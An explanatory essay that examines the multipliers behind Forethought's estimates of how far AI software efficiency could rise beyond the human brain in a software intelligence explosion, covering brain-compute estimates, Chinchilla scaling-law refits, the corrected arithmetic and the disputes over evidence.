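# How much more efficiently than the human brain could AI learn? The multipliers in software-explosion estimates

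## Software explosions, training compute and scaling laws

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of fast AI progress in which AI improves AI software while the supply of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Software here means everything apart from the computation itself: network designs, training algorithms, training data, and the programs that let a trained model use tools or work through long tasks. Forecasting such an explosion requires an estimate of how much the software could improve before it reaches a limit. Nobody can measure this directly, so some forecasters use the human brain as an intermediate reference point. They estimate how much computation a person's learning takes, compare it with the computation used to train an AI, and then ask how much more efficiently a machine could learn than the brain does.

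*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, describes the mechanism. It considers AI that can do all the work of AI research, which it calls ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"). Once such a system exists, each software improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then find the next improvement sooner. But each gain also takes more effort than the last, because researchers pursue the easiest ideas first. Progress accelerates only if the feedback outweighs this rising difficulty. AI systems already do part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could work for at least 16 hours on long tasks.

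Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) turns the argument into a simulation that holds computation constant. Its central quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r stays above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the equations software becomes infinitely efficient in a finite time. Real software has a limit, since no program will give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top expert. The simulation therefore lowers r with every doubling until it reaches zero at the "effective limits", the point beyond which nobody can make software more efficient.

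The headroom, or distance to that point, is the least certain number in the model. Forethought put it at 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first ASARA. Of these, 4 to 10 lie beyond the human brain, a figure that comes from multiplying seven separate gains. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a co-author agreed that the real uncertainty is far wider than the range in the simulation.

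### Units and kinds of efficiency

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, which is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. Training an AI model takes so many FLOP that writers use shorthand such as 1e24, which means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures how fast it is done.

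An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. When gains multiply, their OOMs add, so a hundredfold gain and a tenfold gain together make 2 + 1 = 3 OOMs. A factor of 3 is roughly half an OOM. In an estimate with many factors, modest disagreements about each one can compound into a large disagreement about the product. Seven gains of 3 times each come to about 3.3 OOMs, while seven gains of 10 times each come to 7 OOMs, which is several thousand times larger.

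Effective compute is computation adjusted for software quality. If a new method gets the same result from a quarter of the computation, a run of 1e26 FLOP with the new method counts as 4e26 FLOP with the old one. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) measures the distance to those limits in effective compute, which puts gains from software, better chips and more chips on one scale.

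Training efficiency, the capability obtained per unit of training computation, has risen quickly. In one case Forethought collected, the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a set standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For recent general-purpose models, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

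Sample efficiency is the capability obtained per unit of data or experience, regardless of how much computation is used. A learner can be more sample-efficient than another but less training-efficient. Suppose learner A passes an exam after studying 1,000 pages and uses 1e12 FLOP on each page, or 1e15 in total. Learner B needs 100,000 pages to pass the same exam but uses only 1e9 FLOP on each, or 1e14 in total. A is a hundred times more sample-efficient, but B is ten times more training-efficient. Similarly, a child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, but to tell which of them learns more per FLOP, we would also have to know how much computation the brain uses on each word.

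### The human yardstick

The estimates put human lifetime learning at 1e24 FLOP. This assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP per second for thirty years, which is about 9.5e8 seconds, sleep included, rounded to 1e9.

Only the 30 years are solid. The rate goes back to Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

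- modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do;
- scaling up from a region that machines can already imitate, such as part of the visual system;
- deriving an upper bound from the brain's energy use and the physics of computation;
- reasoning from how much information moves around inside the brain.

He put most weight on modelling the mechanisms, which gave a plausible range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second. Overall, he judged that 1e15 is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 1e21. He also wrote that neuroscience has no consensus on this and asked readers to treat the numbers as tentative.

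Carlsmith also estimated a different quantity from the one the yardstick needs. He asked how much computation would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and said outright that the answer is not a count of what the brain itself does. Multiplying his estimate by a lifetime treats it as such a count. It also treats running and learning as one activity, which is reasonable for a brain, since it learns while it runs. In machine learning the two are separate, and training takes vastly more computation than use. Carlsmith's own example is an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP per picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train.

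Carlsmith's plausible range puts human lifetime learning between 1e22 and 1e26 FLOP. Forethought supposes that training ASARA takes 1e28 FLOP, 4 OOMs more than the 1e24 FLOP it uses for human lifetime learning, and widens the gap to 2 to 6 OOMs to allow for uncertainty in both numbers. Carlsmith's range alone would use up that allowance, leaving no room for uncertainty about ASARA. There is also a small but not negligible probability that the brain needs 1e21 FLOP per second, in which case a lifetime would come to 1e30 FLOP and ASARA would already be the more efficient learner. Forethought's 2025 estimates of software headroom nonetheless all start from 1e24. An error in that figure would shift the brain's position relative to AI, but it would affect the multipliers beyond the brain much less, since most of them are ratios to human learning.

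### The Chinchilla scaling law

One of those multipliers, for training longer than a human life allows, is based on a formula from machine learning. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. To calculate the loss, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then average the results. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, as an equivalent measure. A loss of 1.97 means a perplexity of about 7, the same uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

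Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training data. The constants A and B set how large each penalty is, and the exponents α and β set how fast it shrinks as N or D grows. The formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after the model the team built to test it.

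Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 usable data points from a graph in the 2022 paper and fitted the same formula to them. The original constants did not match the data because the 2022 fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. Rounding in the published paper made the mismatch worse.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
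|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

The exponents mean that returns diminish steeply. With the refitted values, ten times the data cuts the data penalty by a factor of only 2.3, and ten times the parameters cuts the size penalty by a factor of 2.2.

To turn this into a rule for using a compute budget, we need to know how much computation training takes. The usual approximation is C = 6ND, where C is the training computation in FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains where the 6 comes from. Running the network on one token takes about 2N FLOP, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N, for a total of 6N per token. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the approximation against a fuller count for six models and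 found it was within 10%.

Compute-optimal training uses the N and D that give the lowest loss for a given C. At that point, increasing network size by 1% reduces loss as much as increasing data by 1%, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two refitted exponents are nearly equal, so N and D should grow at almost the same rate. With 100 times more compute, the network should be about ten times larger and train on about ten times more tokens. For 5.76e23 FLOP, the refitted constants give about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is where the rule of thumb of about 20 comes from. The constants published in 2022 implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the other two methods in the same paper.

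That was the compute budget for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with about the same compute, using 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. The refitted formula gives losses of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Most of each loss is E, which no training can remove, so the difference is a larger share of the loss that training can reduce than of the total.

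Training Chinchilla took 5.9e23 FLOP (by C = 6ND), more than half of a human lifetime's computation. The model answered 67.6% of exam-style questions across 57 subjects correctly, while experts average 89.8% and ordinary human raters 34.5%. Whether it learned more or less efficiently than a person depends on which person it is compared with and how much credit it gets for breadth.

The rule of 20 holds only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A developer who also cares about running costs may prefer a smaller network with more training. At budgets of 1e26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could narrow the best ratio only to between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter. They also found that the Chinchilla formula fitted badly for five runs with very little data for their size, under 0.4 tokens per parameter. This matters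 for comparisons with the brain, which has far more synapses than experiences and so falls much further below that ratio. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which in most of its comparisons is more accurate than the Chinchilla formula when extrapolated to larger networks or more data.

Loss also differs from capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The constants are also specific to one body of text and the methods of 2022. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's losses on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and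 by about 0.156 a year after that. Larger runs and better software can each produce such a fall, and the trend alone does not separate their effects.

### Upward and downward gains

Better software can give more capability from the same computation (an upward gain) or the same capability from less computation (a downward gain). In everyday AI development the two seem interchangeable. A company with a training method that is four times more efficient can train last year's model with a quarter of the computation, or use the full amount to train a better model.

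Over many OOMs, needing less compute for the same capability is no longer equivalent to getting more capability from the same compute, because computation cannot shrink indefinitely. If human lifetime learning takes 1e24 FLOP, a reduction of 10 OOMs leaves 1e14 FLOP, which is a tenth of a second of brain activity on Carlsmith's middle estimate. That is enough to train Chinchilla on about 240 tokens, less than a page of text, and no algorithm could produce an expert with so little compute. Forethought makes the same point about training a human-level AI with the compute GPT-4 uses for one forward pass, and therefore interprets its headroom as more capability from the same compute.

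Ten OOMs upward means that a run of 1e24 FLOP achieves what the brain's way of learning would achieve with 1e34 FLOP. There is no such obvious floor in this direction, but the gain is much harder to check because nobody can do the larger run to compare. It also requires capability to keep rising with effective compute as it has in the past, an assumption that Forethought itself calls arguably aggressive. In the Chinchilla formula, for example, loss can never fall below E however large the run, so upward gains would have to appear in abilities that loss measures poorly or not at all.

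Most measurements of progress are of downward gains, and they disagree. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025, compared with about 3 a year in an older estimate. The older estimate covered only pretraining, the stage of learning to predict text, while the newer one includes later training. Even the fastest of these rates cannot simply be taken as a measure of upward gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help more in large training runs than in small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one method improves efficiency 1.1 times at 1e20 FLOP and 4 times at 1e25 FLOP. A developer who used it to reproduce a small old model would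 measure almost none of the fourfold gain available at the frontier. Davidson guesses that this has only a small effect on the case for a software intelligence explosion, given how AI companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would show the size of the effect.

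## The published list of multipliers and where its numbers come from

Forecasters cannot extrapolate from past AI progress beyond the training efficiency of the human brain, so Forethought estimated the headroom above that level by listing seven ways in which human learning seems to fall short of the best possible and giving a range for the gain from correcting each one. Three concern the data a person learns from, and four concern how the brain learns.

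| Source of gain | Kind | Range (times) | Range (OOMs) | Calculation behind the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Data | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | Chinchilla law applied to the brain |
| Low share of relevant data | Data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Hours of study in a day (low end only) |
| Data quality | Data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | None |
| Physical constraints | Algorithm | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | None |
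| Variation between humans | Algorithm | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Rule linking computation to IQ |
| Fundamental improvements | Algorithm | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | None |
| Coordination | Algorithm | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | None |
| All seven multiplied | | about 7,000 to 90 trillion | 4 to 14 | |

The data entries cover learning from more and better data than a person gets. A brain has about 1e14 synapses, and a human lifetime is too short to supply as much data as the Chinchilla law would recommend for a network of that size. Much of what people learn also has little to do with the skill in question. Even an expert in machine learning has spent time on poetry and history. The relevant material could also be much better.

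The algorithm entries give reasons an AI could learn more efficiently than a brain. Brains have to meet the physical constraints of a living body. Some people learn much more efficiently than others, which suggests that a typical brain is some way from the limit. Evolution found the brain's learning algorithm by blind search and may have missed better ones. People also have to coordinate through language, whereas copies of an AI might share what they have learned more directly.

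### Multiplying the ranges

The low ends of the ranges multiply to 10 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 7,290, or about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The high ends multiply to 100,000 × 10 × 300 × 100 × 10 × 30 × 10 = 9e13, or about 14 OOMs. At the low end, data and algorithm gains contribute about 2 OOMs each. At the high end, data gains contribute 8.5 OOMs and algorithm gains 5.5. The entry for too little data accounts for 5 of the 14 OOMs.

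Six of the seven ranges start at 3. The low total therefore comes mostly from assuming that every source on the list gives at least a threefold gain. If those six sources each gave only a 1.5-fold gain, the low total would fall from about 4 OOMs to about 2. Under the same assumption, adding an eighth source, however speculative, would raise both ends of the estimate by at least half an OOM.

Forethought lowered the top of the range from 14 OOMs to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and it suspected that some of the entries overlap. It then added the gap of 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA's training and human lifetime learning, for a total of 6 OOMs (2 + 4) at the low end and 16 (6 + 10) at the high end. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought also describes the total as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

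The simulation draws the total distance at random between 6 and 16 OOMs, with every value equally likely, instead of drawing the seven multipliers separately. If the seven guesses were independent, their total would land near the middle of the range far more often than near either end, because an extreme total needs nearly all the guesses to be off in the same direction. A shared error, such as general optimism among the people who supplied the guesses, would make extreme totals more common. An even spread is a simple way to handle not knowing whether the errors are independent or shared, but the hard limits at 6 and 16 are difficult to defend when Forethought thinks some of the gains could exceed their upper estimates.

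### How the estimate changed

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) had already broken up the question in this way. It treated the returns to larger brains, faster thinking and larger populations separately, and drew on evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth. Forethought's list has only loose equivalents of these because it covers training efficiency alone. Speed and population appear elsewhere in Forethought's model, which defines ASARA, for instance, as AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

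The range for gains beyond the brain appeared in February 2025, before the list. In their research note, Davidson and colleagues briefly named the same seven factors and gave them a combined 4 to 12 OOMs, citing a forthcoming paper by Davidson. They added 5 OOMs for the gap between AI and human learning, based on 1e29 FLOP to train GPT-6 and 1e24 for a human lifetime. The GPT-6 figure assumed that its training compute would exceed GPT-4's by as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. The total was 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of 13. They called the note rough and said they were less confident in its methods and conclusions.

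A month later, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gave about 13 OOMs in its summary but about 12 in the main text. The 12 consist of the same 5 OOMs plus 7 beyond the brain. The August paper, which contains the full list, assumed a training run ten times smaller for ASARA and gave a range for the gap instead of a single figure.

| Version | Gap between AI and human learning (OOMs) | Gains beyond the brain (OOMs) | Total (OOMs) | Midpoint |
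|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 5 | 4 to 12 | 9 to 17 | 13 |
| March 2025 | 5 | about 7 | about 12 (13 in the summary) | 12 |
| August 2025, first version | 2 to 6 | 4 to 12, cut to 4 to 10 | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| August 2025, corrected | 2 to 6 | 4 to 14, cut to 4 to 10 | 6 to 16 | 11 |

The last change corrected an arithmetic error. The first version of the August paper gave the product of the high ends as 12 OOMs. Lukas Finnveden, commenting online, added up the seven upper figures and got 5 + 1 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 14. He also noted that 14 might be too low, since Forethought describes the gain from more relevant data as "at least" 3 to 10 times. Tom Davidson, a co-author, agreed and corrected the text, but left the top of the range in the simulation at 10 OOMs. The reduction for overlap and implausibility therefore grew from 2 OOMs to 4 (from a factor of 100 to 10,000), with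 no new argument for it. The February note also gives an upper figure of 12, so the error may date from then.

Davidson then checked how much this mattered by rerunning the simulation with an upper bound of 16 OOMs beyond the brain instead of 10, adding the missing 4 and another 2 for upper figures that were too low. The chance of more than three years of AI progress in a single year hardly changed. The chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rose from around 15% to about 25%, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

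This pattern arises because r falls linearly to zero at the effective limits. Progress accelerates only while r is above 1, so if r starts at r₀, acceleration lasts for the first 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the limits. With Forethought's median starting value of 1.2, that is the first sixth, or about 1.8 OOMs if the limits are 11 OOMs away and 2.7 if they are 16 OOMs away. With a starting value of 3.6, the top of Forethought's range, acceleration lasts for 72% of the distance, or about 8 and 11.6 OOMs respectively. The multipliers therefore have little influence on whether a modest explosion happens, but they greatly affect how far an extreme one could go.

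### Interviews, guesses and calculations

Davidson explained in the online comments how he arrived at the ranges. He interviewed people about ways in which learning could become more efficient than the brain's, asked them to guess how large the gains would be, and had others review the results. One reviewer pointed out that there could be further fundamental improvements that nobody had listed, so Davidson added an entry for them to avoid biasing the estimate downwards. He thought a week of research and expert interviews could substantially improve the whole estimate.

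Readers can follow at least part of the calculation for three of the seven ranges. To estimate the multiplier for too little data, Forethought extended the Chinchilla law to a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. It read a gain of more than 5 OOMs off a graph, while Tamay Besiroglu, who also led the refitting of the Chinchilla constants, wrote code that gave 4.5 OOMs. The range of 1 to 5 OOMs allows for the possibility that the brain follows a different law.

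For the share of relevant data, Forethought explains in a footnote that the low end of 3 compares a person who spends 8 hours a day on focused learning with an AI that can do so 24 hours a day. Forethought doesn't explain the high end of 10, but by the same reasoning it would describe a person who spends 2.4 hours a day on relevant study, which is plausible as an average over many years of life.

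The range for variation between humans depends entirely on a rough rule that doubling the computation in human lifetime learning is equivalent to gaining about 30 IQ points. A difference of 100 points is then 3.3 doublings, or a factor of 10. By the same rule, the low end of 3 corresponds to about 48 points.

The other four entries are data quality, physical constraints, fundamental improvements and coordination. There is a reason to expect some gain from each, but no calculation connects that reason to the number. All four ranges start and end at half-OOM steps (3, 10, 30, 100 or 300), as one would expect of rough guesses.

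The three entries with some calculation behind them multiply to between 90 and 10,000,000, or about 2 to 7 OOMs. The four without one multiply to between 81 and 9,000,000, also about 2 to 7 OOMs. So about half of the estimate's OOMs, at both the low and high ends, come from numbers whose origin a reader cannot retrace. Someone who accepted only the first three entries would still expect human learning to be at least about 100 times less efficient than the limit, but 5 of those entries' 7 OOMs at the high end come from applying the Chinchilla law to a brain.

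### The dispute over the evidence

One reader objected in the comments on the August paper that its model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The reader asked why fundamental improvements should be worth 3 to 30 times, and not 300 times or 3 million. Better data might improve learning 300-fold, the reader argued, but nothing in the paper ruled out 3,000-fold or 3-million-fold, and known physical limits hardly narrow the range.

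The limit on computing hardware shows why that last point is correct. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Davidson and colleagues used it to estimate that chips could reach about 3e19 FLOP per joule, roughly 6.5 OOMs better than today's. This caps how many operations a given amount of energy can power, but it doesn't determine how many a learner needs to master a subject, which is what the multipliers are about.

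The reader's broader concern was presentation. The paper is about 40 pages long and includes a growth model borrowed from economics and a Monte Carlo simulation, which reruns the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Someone who looked only at the headline results could easily assume they were based on evidence about the limits.

Davidson answered that the model itself is only four lines of code and that the length comes from examining each input from several angles. But he accepted much of the criticism of the limits. He wrote that the entry for fundamental improvements in effect covers all other possible improvements and is "especially ungrounded". Forethought then added warnings to the paper, including that the estimate of the limits involves "a fair amount of guesswork" and that the gains from physical constraints and fundamental improvements could plausibly exceed the upper figures.

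He disputed the claim that the paper contains no evidence about how large an explosion could be, and gave five reasons. Two of them concern how soon progress would slow down. One is evidence that r may already be below 1, in which case an explosion would fade early wherever the limits are. The other is that 10 OOMs is a very large gain by the standards of machine learning, so r could well fall below 1 along the way. Erdil and Barnett (2025), whom Forethought cites as sceptics, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond one OOM of algorithmic progress. Arguments like these can put a limit on the size of an explosion without knowledge of the multipliers, but they cannot support the numbers in the list.

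The comparison with past progress also involves a different kind of efficiency gain. Epoch AI found that the training efficiency for reaching GPT-2's level of performance rose by 2 OOMs in three years, and it did not find a much larger gain over any period. Finnveden pointed out that these are downward gains (the same performance with less compute), while Forethought's headroom consists of upward ones (better performance with the same compute). Davidson agreed that this weakens the argument against a high upper figure. He knew of no data on upward gains but suggested a way to get some. Researchers could train the best possible model today with the compute once used for GPT-2 or GPT-3, then use the scaling trends of that time to work out how much compute an equally good model would have needed.

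His third reason was the estimate of the gap between ASARA and human learning, which is irrelevant to the multipliers because they measure gains beyond the brain's efficiency. His other two reasons concern the multipliers themselves. For some entries, such as too little data, readers can see where the number came from and argue with it. For the others, Davidson said the interviews still gave some information, because they might have turned up no significant way to improve on the brain but instead turned up several whose effects could be large.

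This last argument is reasonable, but people asked for ways to beat the brain will tend to think of some. Their answers are better evidence that a gain exists than that it is 30 times rather than 3,000. Davidson conceded something close to this when he wrote that the paper would do little to persuade a reader who already believed that one of the factors was enormous. It would also do little to persuade a reader who believes that a factor is tiny, since nothing in it rules out a gain of only 1.5 times from coordination. So for the four entries without a calculation, the objection holds at both ends of the range.

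Forethought's later *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) raises a consideration that could affect one of these four, data quality, but gives no new figure for it. It argues that improving training data gets harder above the "human-quality ceiling", the best data that developers can readily derive from human experts and their work. Part of the gain from data quality lies below that ceiling, because most people learn from teachers and textbooks well short of the best. For the rest, an AI would have to produce better material than any expert could, which would take computation that the range of 3 to 300 does not separately account for. Forethought expects this and other data problems to slow a software intelligence explosion, but would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long.

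## Training for longer than a human lifetime

The largest multiplier on the list, 10 to 100,000 times, is for giving a learner enough data. Forethought counts each of the brain's 1e14 synapses as a parameter and each of the 1e9 seconds in a 30-year life as a data point. The Chinchilla rule of thumb calls for about 20 data points per parameter, but the brain gets only one per 100,000 synapses. By that standard, the brain would need 2 million times more data. A far smaller network with far more experience could have learned as much with much less computation.

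The proposed explanation is that animals die too soon. Evolution could enlarge the brain, but it could not give people the thousands of years they would need to make full use of it. AI training is not limited by a lifespan. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 44,000 years to read at one token per second.

### The worked example

The Chinchilla formula gives the size of the gain, with synapses counted as parameters (N = 1e14) and D = 1e9 data points. With the refitted constants, the penalty for limited size is 482.01/(1e14)^0.3478, or 0.0065, and the penalty for limited data is 2085.43/(1e9)^0.3658, or 1.064. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.817 gives a total of 2.89. More than 99% of the loss that training could remove comes from the shortage of data, so nearly all of the synapses do little to reduce the loss.

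The network that reaches the same loss with the least training compute has nearly equal penalties, 0.549 for size and 0.522 for data. These correspond to about 290 million parameters and 7 billion tokens. By the usual approximation C = 6ND, training that network takes 1.2e19 FLOP, while training the brain-sized one takes 6e23. The ratio is about 49,000, or 4.7 OOMs.

| | Published constants, rounded | Published constants, unrounded | Refitted constants |
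|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at N = 1e14, D = 1e9 | 2.94 | 2.82 | 2.89 |
| Parameters of the cheapest equal network | 2.5e8 | 3.5e8 | 2.9e8 |
| Tokens to train it | 8.4e9 | 8.3e9 | 7.0e9 |
| FLOP to train it | 1.3e19 | 1.7e19 | 1.2e19 |
| Saving (OOMs) | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |

The middle column uses more precise values that Besiroglu and colleagues found in comments in the source file of the 2022 paper. These values reproduce the 4.5 OOMs that Forethought reports. All three sets of constants give results within 0.2 OOMs of each other, so the choice between them matters much less than the inputs or the assumption that equal loss means equal learning.

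If the formula applied to people, a 30-year-old would be on a par with a language model about 240 times smaller than Chinchilla, even though Chinchilla fell well short of human experts on exam questions. The comparison may be roughly right for predicting text. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), notes that even GPT-2 appears to predict the next token better than people do, although it is much worse at almost everything else. In that case, though, loss is a poor measure of what people learn, and knowing how much less training is needed to reach the same loss does little to show how much training an expert would need.

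### Upward gains from more data

The 4.5 OOMs are a downward saving, whereas Forethought's headroom consists of upward gains. To calculate the upward gain, we have to allocate the brain's 6e23 FLOP in the best proportions and estimate how much compute it would take to get the same result the brain's way.

That budget is almost the same as Chinchilla's, so the best network to train with it would be much like Chinchilla, with a loss of 1.97. The computation a brain-like learner would need to reach the same loss depends on how it uses the extra computation.

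A learner with a bigger brain that still lived for only 30 years would never reach the target loss. With D fixed at 1e9, the data penalty alone keeps the loss above 2.88, however many synapses the brain has. On this reading, the upward gain is infinite.

If the brain stays the same size but lives longer, it reaches a loss of 1.97 after about 2.1e11 seconds, or more than 6,000 years. This takes about 210 times the computation of an ordinary life, so the upward gain is only 2.3 OOMs. If brain size and lifespan grow together, each has to increase by a factor of about 190, for a gain of 4.6 OOMs.

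All three answers come from the same formula and constants. The second seems closest to the idea that people do not live long enough, and it gives a gain of hundreds of times rather than tens of thousands. The 4.6 OOMs from growing both together is close to the downward figure because the two exponents are nearly equal, so the penalty for bad proportions is about the same at every scale. The reported 4.5 OOMs is therefore an upward gain only if we also assume that a brain given more computation would keep its present ratio of experience to synapses.

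### What counts as one data point

The constants in the formula are for data measured in tokens, so putting in 1e9 for the brain assumes that a person learns as much from a second of life as a language model learns from one token. The scaling law doesn't support this assumption, because its unit of data is a convention. Hoffmann's team could have counted data in blocks of 1,000 tokens, roughly what some models process in one pass. The networks and their losses would have been the same. Of the formula's constants, only B would have changed, from 2085 to about 167 in the refitted version, and the rule of thumb would have been 0.02 data points per parameter instead of 20.

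The law describes how loss changes as a given kind of network gets more parameters or more data. We can't use it to conclude that a brain is short of data without first deciding how much experience is equivalent to a token, and estimates of that differ by many orders of magnitude.

Counting only language gives the lowest estimates. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Including the other senses raises its estimate to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Others have estimated how many times signals could pass through the brain in a lifetime. Neurons can fire at most a few hundred times a second, which gives around 3e11 passes.

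The table shows how much computation the cheapest equal network would save under different counts. Each row treats the brain's own computation as 6ND.

| Way of counting | Data points in a lifetime | Saving in OOMs, published constants | Saving in OOMs, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read by adulthood | 2e8 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| One per second | 1e9 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| All the senses, converted into tokens | 1e11 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
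| 1,000 per second | 1e12 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 per synapse | 2e15 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The last row requires 2 million data points per second, which is roughly what we get if we count the raw signal from the eyes. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that a human retina sends the brain about 1e7 bits per second. At Chinchilla's loss, a token of text carries about 2.8 bits. The retina would then supply the equivalent of 3.5 million tokens per second, or more than 20 per synapse over a lifetime, even excluding the third of life spent asleep. By this count, the brain gets all the data it needs within a lifetime, so the multiplier disappears.

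The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister give a very different estimate of about 10 bits per second for human thought and action, although the senses take in about a billion. Ten bits is three or four tokens, so by that estimate a lifetime holds about 3.5e9 data points and the saving is still a little over 4 OOMs. But synapses don't necessarily learn at the same rate as people think and act. The visual system could be learning from a great deal of input that never affects a decision.

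There are good reasons to discount the raw signal. Gwern calls its bit rate meaningless because most of what a person sees from one moment to the next is predictable. Someone looking at a screen in a room receives millions of bits a second but very little new information. Attempts to measure the content of an image usually put it at a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. People born blind or deaf lose a large part of this input, yet their general intelligence is often normal. Dwarkesh Podcast adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. For abstract abilities, then, the useful count is probably much closer to the top of the table than to the bottom. The evidence does not settle whether it is 1e9 or 1e11, a difference that changes the multiplier about a hundredfold.

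The number of data points also affects the estimate of the brain's computation. With one data point per second, 6ND comes to 6e23 FLOP, close to the 1e24 that the estimates use for human lifetime learning. With 1,000 per second, it comes to 6e26, which is above the entire lifetime range implied by Carlsmith's plausible values. Keeping the 1e24 figure with the higher count requires assuming that each data point involves only a small part of the brain. In that case, a network with the ideal ratio of parameters to data would need between 3e24 FLOP (published constants) and 1.2e25 FLOP (refitted constants) to reach the same loss, so the brain would already be 3 to 12 times more efficient. At a fixed 1e24 FLOP, the multiplier disappears well before the count reaches 20 data points per synapse.

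### Whether the law applies to brains

Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to transformers, the standard design for language models. A brain is not a transformer, does not learn mainly from text, and has about 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest of those networks had parameters. Its ratio of data to parameters is even further outside the range of the fitted networks. The formula fitted badly for five runs with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that losses in these runs were up to 70% higher than in other networks trained with similar computation, and could not explain why. At one data point per second, the brain's ratio is 40,000 times lower than 0.4.

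If that misfit were a general feature of oversized networks, the brain would look even more wasteful than the formula implies. But people learn remarkably well from little data, which suggests the opposite. Dwarkesh Podcast uses the formula to estimate the size of the discrepancy. The formula adds the penalties for limited size and limited data, so a bigger network can compensate for missing data only until its size penalty reaches zero. If a network starts with the ideal ratio of parameters to data, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed for the same loss by a factor of only about ten (8.5 with the published constants and 7.1 with the refitted ones). Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to a million times as many as a person hears and reads. At most one of those six orders of magnitude could come from the brain's size, so the podcast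 concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

That conclusion is a problem for the multiplier, because if people are on a different curve, the Chinchilla constants can't be used to calculate how far the brain is from its own optimum. The brain's best ratio might be one data point per parameter, or one per thousand parameters.

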